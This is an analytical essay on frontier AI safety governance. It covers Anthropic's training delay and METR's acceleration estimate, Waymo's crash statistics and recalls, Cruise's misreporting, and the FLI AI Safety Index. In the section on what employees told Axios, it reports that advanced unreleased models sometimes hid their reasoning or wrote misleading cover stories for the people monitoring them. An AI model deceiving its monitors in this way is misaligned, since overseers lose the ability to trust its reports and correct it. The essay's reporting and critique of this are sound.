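Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets others watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. That is true, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. But a promise to slow down isn't worth much unless outsiders can check it, so it was reasonable to start with evaluators. Amodei said the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were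 merely unfavourable.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it has the same weakness as the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. However, backing out alone is more awkward for a company that signed alongside others.

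### How fast Anthropic was moving

While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR researchers were inside Anthropic measuring its speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they worked there from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff interviews and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the main measurement behind this estimate was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

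METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than replacing them. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The employees had answered quickly, and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

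The estimate could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, and real research is messier. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Readers can't resolve these doubts themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access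 and free use of their models.

The review also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it already had. The 2023 promise required Anthropic to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy leaves the decision to pause largely to Anthropic. McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold.

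### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

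The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how senior they are or how common their views are. However, two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and OpenAI had already reported deceptive behaviour when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

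Anthropic did not dispute the main point. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

### The delay and the 14-day wait

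Six days later, Amodei explained the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

| What Anthropic announced | Details | What outsiders can see for themselves |
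|---|---|---|
| A delay to pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Neither the original date nor the new one |
| A halt to general release of new frontier models | In place until safety and security catch up | Whether such a model goes on sale |
| Staff moves | Dozens of technical employees already moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others following | Very little |
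| A wait before new models help to build their successors | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Nothing, unless Anthropic or an evaluator publishes records |

The staff moves are probably the most useful of these measures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the staff who had already moved came mainly from teams that train and run the models, and the next group includes senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is a lot of repair work, but it also means that a company guarding some of the world's most valuable software had thousands of weaknesses in its systems.

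During the 14-day wait, Anthropic will not use the new model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety, security and alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. It is a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

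A two-week wait could matter at Anthropic's current pace. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each was the newest for about six weeks, the wait would take up roughly a third of that time. But researchers could keep using the previous model, so Anthropic would lose only the advantage of the new one. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. For example, a better way to find errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than his company's own.

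### How the halt fits with the release of Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei said the company had halted the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News reports both the halt and the continued updates to Fable and Mythos.

These are consistent if the halt applies to models more capable than those already on sale. Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that block misuse improve. The three models that METR examined are the most likely candidates. Mills also reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood open for more than 150 years, using a Claude research model that the company has not released. Fable 5.2, by contrast, was an update to a product that already had safeguards, and Anthropic had deliberately limited its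 ability to help build AI.

On this reading, the halt is real but limited. Customers received a better and cheaper Fable in November, while the strongest models stayed inside the company. The halt makes the public safer from misuse of those models but does not reduce the risks of using them internally.

### What six weeks is worth

Suppose that the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Four months is about 122 days and six weeks is 42, so the delay equals 42/122, or about a third of a doubling. The lost growth is then

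2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27

If a company whose best model can handle 20-hour tasks stopped completely for six weeks, it would still be at 20 hours, when it would normally have reached about 25.

This calculation assumes that progress is steady, that it stops completely during the delay, and that the company never makes up the lost time. The second assumption is clearly false, because Anthropic postponed one large training run while smaller research continued, and it could also keep improving models it had already pretrained. If that work produced half the usual progress, the factor would fall to about 1.13. If the doubling time had shortened to three months, the factor for a complete stop would be about 1.38.

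If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic now makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, a delay that stopped all progress for six weeks would reduce that to about 1.8 years' worth. The company would still be moving much faster than it did in 2024.

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. That supports Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial", but only if the rival doesn't slow down too, and OpenAI had also interrupted its training that autumn.

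### Whether the delay was costly

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. This doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because funds that track MSCI's global stock indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the company to those indexes at that day's close. The shares were also well below their level on the first day of trading, when Anthropic was worth $2 trillion. According to Scripps News, its value had since settled at around $1.3 trillion. The rise shows only that any alarm about the delay didn't outweigh everything else affecting the price.

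Amodei said that delaying model launches, both to customers and internally, had been costly. It probably was, but Anthropic hasn't given outsiders a figure they could check, and it kept selling its existing models throughout.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the more basic question of whether Anthropic had delayed anything, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and would then have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. The question is reasonable, because METR found that three models had recently completed training. If the company had plenty of refining to do, a gap before the next large run would have set it back less.

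The best evidence that Anthropic did delay something is in the prospectus for its share sale. Tech Trenches reports that on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and listed this among the risks to its business. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so even the Tech Trenches author, who is very critical, believes that Anthropic postponed something. But the company still sets the dates and will decide when its safety work is good enough for training to begin.

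The embedded evaluators could eventually confirm the schedule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic's commitment to them but says AI companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic would lose little by letting an evaluator publish the January run's planned and actual start dates.

### What would make Anthropic stop now

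Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop".

That sentence is the closest thing Anthropic now has to its 2023 promise, but it is much weaker. Under the original policy, specified test results would have triggered a pause, whereas a pause now depends on the people who run the company changing their minds. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would notice if he were wrong.

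Amodei answers that the public should not rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models that cross set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. It would also require risk assessments before companies use new frontier models internally, which goes further than the White House accord.

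OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills reports that Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement included no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Without these, outsiders could not tell when OpenAI should stop.

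Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched Amodei's essays. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the part about state rules, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

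## Waymo: driverless cars and a safety record that can be counted

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis without human drivers in 15 American metropolitan areas. The cars rely on AI that can kill people, and the company has introduced them in steps. Their safety is much easier to measure than a language model's, because road crashes are common, police forces have recorded them for decades, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of their driverless cars. Outsiders can therefore compare Waymo's claims with its results, which nobody can do for the safety value of Anthropic's six-week delay.

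### From safety drivers to freeways

Waymo first tested its cars with trained safety drivers who could take the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this supervised driving. When a safety driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise, so a crash the driver had prevented still counted against the software. Without that step, supervised driving is weak evidence of safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human-driven cars, but this comparison did not show how the test cars would do alone.

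From 2017, Waymo invited selected Phoenix residents to ride in its cars, at first with a safety driver. It opened its driverless service there to the public in October 2020 (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In San Francisco, its employees rode without a driver before the public could. By early 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in those miles that a driver would normally have reported to the police.

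Waymo enters new cities in a similar way, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Employees began riding on freeways (motorways) in Phoenix in 2024, and paying passengers only in November 2025, five years after the public launch.

### What Waymo has to show before each step

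Waymo applies the same kind of internal review to new places, conditions and software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the aim as avoiding "unreasonable risk". Engineers list what could go wrong with the vehicle, its driving and the running of the service, set criteria for each, and check the evidence against them. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) gives avoiding incidents, completing journeys and obeying traffic rules as examples of these criteria.

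Waymo assembles the results into a safety case and separately assesses whether that case is credible. After launch, it monitors whether the cars perform as well as it predicted in the review.

Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo measures its software's collision avoidance against a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. Simulations are weaker evidence than a record on real roads, but a company can run them before putting anyone at risk.

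The published descriptions of Waymo's review explain the kinds of criteria but not the pass mark for each step, and Waymo itself decides whether it has passed. OpenAI likewise decided for itself that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. But Waymo also needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict or suspend them.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

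The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It takes Waymo's crashes from the company's reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas, and sorts both into 11 types.

Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, whereas NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for them. They also excluded freeways from the human figures and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

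They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's figures use the second method, so a fair comparison has to use it for human drivers too.

According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows Waymo's latest reported counts of injury crashes. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, the usual one for rare events, with the human benchmark treated as certain.

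| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
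| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The reductions have hardly changed since the 2025 study, although Waymo has now driven almost five times as far. Rear-end crashes are the only type without a very large reduction, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of them, since a car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

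The overall injury figure is easy to check by hand. Human drivers in the same places would have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so over Waymo's mileage the expected number is

271.3 × 3.77 ≈ 1,023

Waymo had about 182 crashes, 841 fewer than the expected 1,023, which is a reduction of 82%. Some of that difference comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the expected number would be 68% of 1,023, or about 696, and the reduction would still be 74%.

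Early results were much less certain. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million miles, lower than the current 0.67. But that figure was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2.

### Why deaths take far more miles to judge

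The rarer an outcome is, the further a fleet must drive before anyone can compare its rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reports three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. That is a 95% reduction, with an interval of about 85% to 99%, so the evidence on serious harm is already good.

A single death in Waymo's 271.3 million miles couldn't prove that its cars were safer than human drivers. Americans had about 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce about 3.6 deaths, but there would still be a 12% chance of one death or none. The national rate is only a rough guide to city streets because it also includes freeways and country roads.

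Suppose instead that a fleet's true rate is half the human rate. To be reasonably sure that the fleet's rate is lower, statisticians would need data over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have about 16 events. The fleet would have about 8, which is just few enough to show a difference. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that distance is 4.2 million miles. For deaths, at 1.34 per 100 million miles, it is about 1.2 billion miles, more than four times Waymo's total so far.

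Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for one. It counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category.

### Objections to the crash studies

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main studies, but journals reviewed their methods, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculations. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes, but outsiders depend on the company for its mileage. Overstated mileage could explain the whole improvement only if Waymo had driven about 48 million miles instead of the 271 million it reports. An error that large is hard to believe, especially as California regulators also collect the company's mileage.

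*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it can't show how often the cars crash. If Waymo's intersection crashes fell faster than its other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of the total. In Waymo's newest figures, their share of injury crashes falls from 39% to 8%. The paper, which covers driverless cars from all companies that report to NHTSA, finds that the two approaches give results in the same direction.

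The best independent study of crash rates comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure.

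The results varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only crashes with injuries. Judging by the IIHS figure, a large reduction in injury crashes does not guarantee an equally large reduction in crashes that cause only minor damage.

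Another objection is to the human benchmark, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than humans is still an unacceptable standard. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how its cars affect current road safety. It would also like to compare them with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover.

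A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this by comparing Waymo with people driving fairly new cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general. The age of other people's cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

Easier driving conditions could explain more of the reduction. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhoods deals with some of this, but the data don't allow a similar adjustment for the time of day, and the cities in the comparison get hardly any snow. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the cars' miles in California carry no passenger, which could also lower the injury count because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers this convincingly by pointing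 out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbags inflated also fell by 82%.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, The Verge Today reports. This argument is weaker, because the certainty of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo has had and how much its crash rate differs from that of human drivers. The human drivers' mileage hardly matters once it is large.

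A more serious limitation is that Waymo leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out such crashes for human drivers too. If a Waymo swerved and made two other cars collide, the crash would not count. A dangerous mistake that happened to hurt nobody would not count either.

### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the Austin school district documented 19 more cases. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it passed the bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents, given how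 many miles Waymo's cars drive.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused the request, which would have meant losing more than eight hours of business every school day. It could at least have kept its cars away from bus routes until the district was satisfied.

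Waymo had updated its software by 17 November and said the cars were now better than human drivers at this task. On 1 December, the district reported a 20th citation. Waymo then filed a voluntary recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. For a driverless car, a recall usually means that the company reports a defect to NHTSA and sends out new software, so the cars don't need to go to a garage.

The fix may have been inadequate. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers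 set a low standard here. But the software had taken the precaution of referring the question to a person, who answered it wrongly, so a readiness review has to test the staff as well as the car.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

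None of this affected the injury figures, because no child was hurt. But a car that illegally passes a school bus could kill a child, and a regulator shouldn't wait until there are enough deaths to calculate a rate.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the child got out of the last of five vehicles queued at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

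A remote assistant called 911, and the car later moved to the kerb and stayed there until the police came. The NTSB has video from the school and the car, so investigators don't have to rely on Waymo's description. They still have to judge whether 17 miles per hour was slow enough beside a line of cars near a school. NHTSA is also investigating, and both inquiries were still open in late November.

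### The freeway ban

In spring 2026, within months of Waymo starting its freeway service, its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. The company suspended freeway rides in May and filed a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, reporting more than a dozen such incidents. It started using freeways again in July.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but on 11 November the DMV banned its driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

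Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, which the DMV could not have required. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways in a state like California could change the routes, length and cost of rides, so the suspension was a real sacrifice. But Waymo had also stopped in May, decided its cars were ready, and then seen them make the same kind of mistake. The school-bus fix had followed a similar course. Waymo seems better at stopping and reporting a problem than at judging when it has solved it.

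On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after a car lost sight of the officer whose directions it was following. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

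Waymo's good crash record can't be used to defend its freeway driving, because its published comparison covers only surface streets. The company had driven too few freeway miles to make a similar comparison for freeways.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until an accident there on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

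Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day. The department later said they had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, concluded that staff had tried to play it all but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Cruise's employees already knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

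On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company updated the software that had caused the dragging, but could not repair its relations with regulators as quickly. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

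The DMV treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise in 2026. It banned Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets, even though one of its cars had hit a child. The child's injuries were minor and Waymo had a much longer safety record, but the DMV had also named misrepresentation as a reason for suspending Cruise. If Cruise's staff had described the dragging at the first meeting, the company might still have lost its permits for a while, but it would have had a much better chance of getting them back.

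## How outside graders score AI companies

Waymo's safety record is a count of crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable count for language models, so outside groups grade the companies' practices instead. One of the broadest sets of grades is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

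### How the index works

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent each company a survey, which five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators, each on a single topic, in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws
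- current harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4): how well the company's published policy identifies, measures and controls risks
- existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
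- information sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and lobbying on AI laws

Seven academics and policy experts gave the grades. Each graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

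| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
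| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In the previous edition, from December 2025, OpenAI had a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Meta each had a D. Meta's grade has risen slightly since then.

### Why the top three came out ahead

Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment. The reviewers found its safety framework the most detailed. They noted that it names an officer responsible for the policy and provides for outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures. Anthropic was also the only company that published both its models' system prompts (the standing instructions they receive before a user types anything) and a specification of how the models should behave. But the reviewers pointed out that no independent party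 had audited its safety tests.

OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and used a more varied group of outside testers. The reviewers objected that its executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews serious risks. They also cited lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI's changing positions on proposed AI laws.

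The reviewers gave Google DeepMind credit for extending its safety framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and for marking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. But they could not tell who inside the company could stop a release if senior executives wanted it to go ahead. They also saw a gap between chief executive Demis Hassabis's public statements and Google's lobbying.

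None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helped people do something dangerous, and hardly any had let independent experts review its safety tests. In existential safety, the reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on studying models' internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

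### Checking the arithmetic

Anthropic's six published letters do not average to its published score:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

Anthropic's published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which the letter grades don't show. The institute also appears to round down, giving a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though its score is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+, and the grade table lists it as a C, although the institute calls it a C+ in one place in its text.

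Some readers may want to exclude existential safety, since it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Excluding it raises all three scores but doesn't change their order.

| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Average of five letters, without existential safety | Likely exact score without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.85–2.93 |
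| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.40–2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.15–2.21 |

The last column assumes that the institute rounds down. Anthropic's six exact domain scores must add up to about 6 × 2.66, or 15.96. Its D+ in existential safety is a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so the other five add up to between 14.26 and 14.66 and average between 2.85 and 2.93. Rounded down, Anthropic's average would be a B- and OpenAI's a C+.

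Other changes to the weights would make little difference to the top of the ranking. Google DeepMind doesn't have a higher letter grade than OpenAI in any domain, and OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment counted for far more than the other domains.

The letter grades are much less stable. Suppose four reviewers graded one domain, and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C+. The domain average would rise by 0.7/4, or about 0.18, and the overall score by about 0.03, to 2.31. OpenAI would then have kept its C+ from December instead of being downgraded.

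### The retreat from promises to pause

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic did this when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind's newer framework effectively cancels earlier versions' commitments to pause. A reviewer judged that Meta had backslid too.

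By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all supported being able to slow or pause development, but only if other leading developers stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. They had not said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

This is probably the institute's most reliable finding, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy, but it had little effect on the grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework and the same overall grade as in December. The reviewers were grading the whole framework, and Anthropic's remained more detailed than its competitors' even without the promise.

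### Two graders with narrower aims

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, grades only what those companies promise in writing. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100%, and a company that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that commits to it. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%.

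SaferAI's standard is deliberately demanding, but the companies could score much higher by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. The potential improvement was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

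The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies, awarding one point for each of 100 possible disclosures. These cover how a company built its model, what the model can do, how the company released it, and how people use it.

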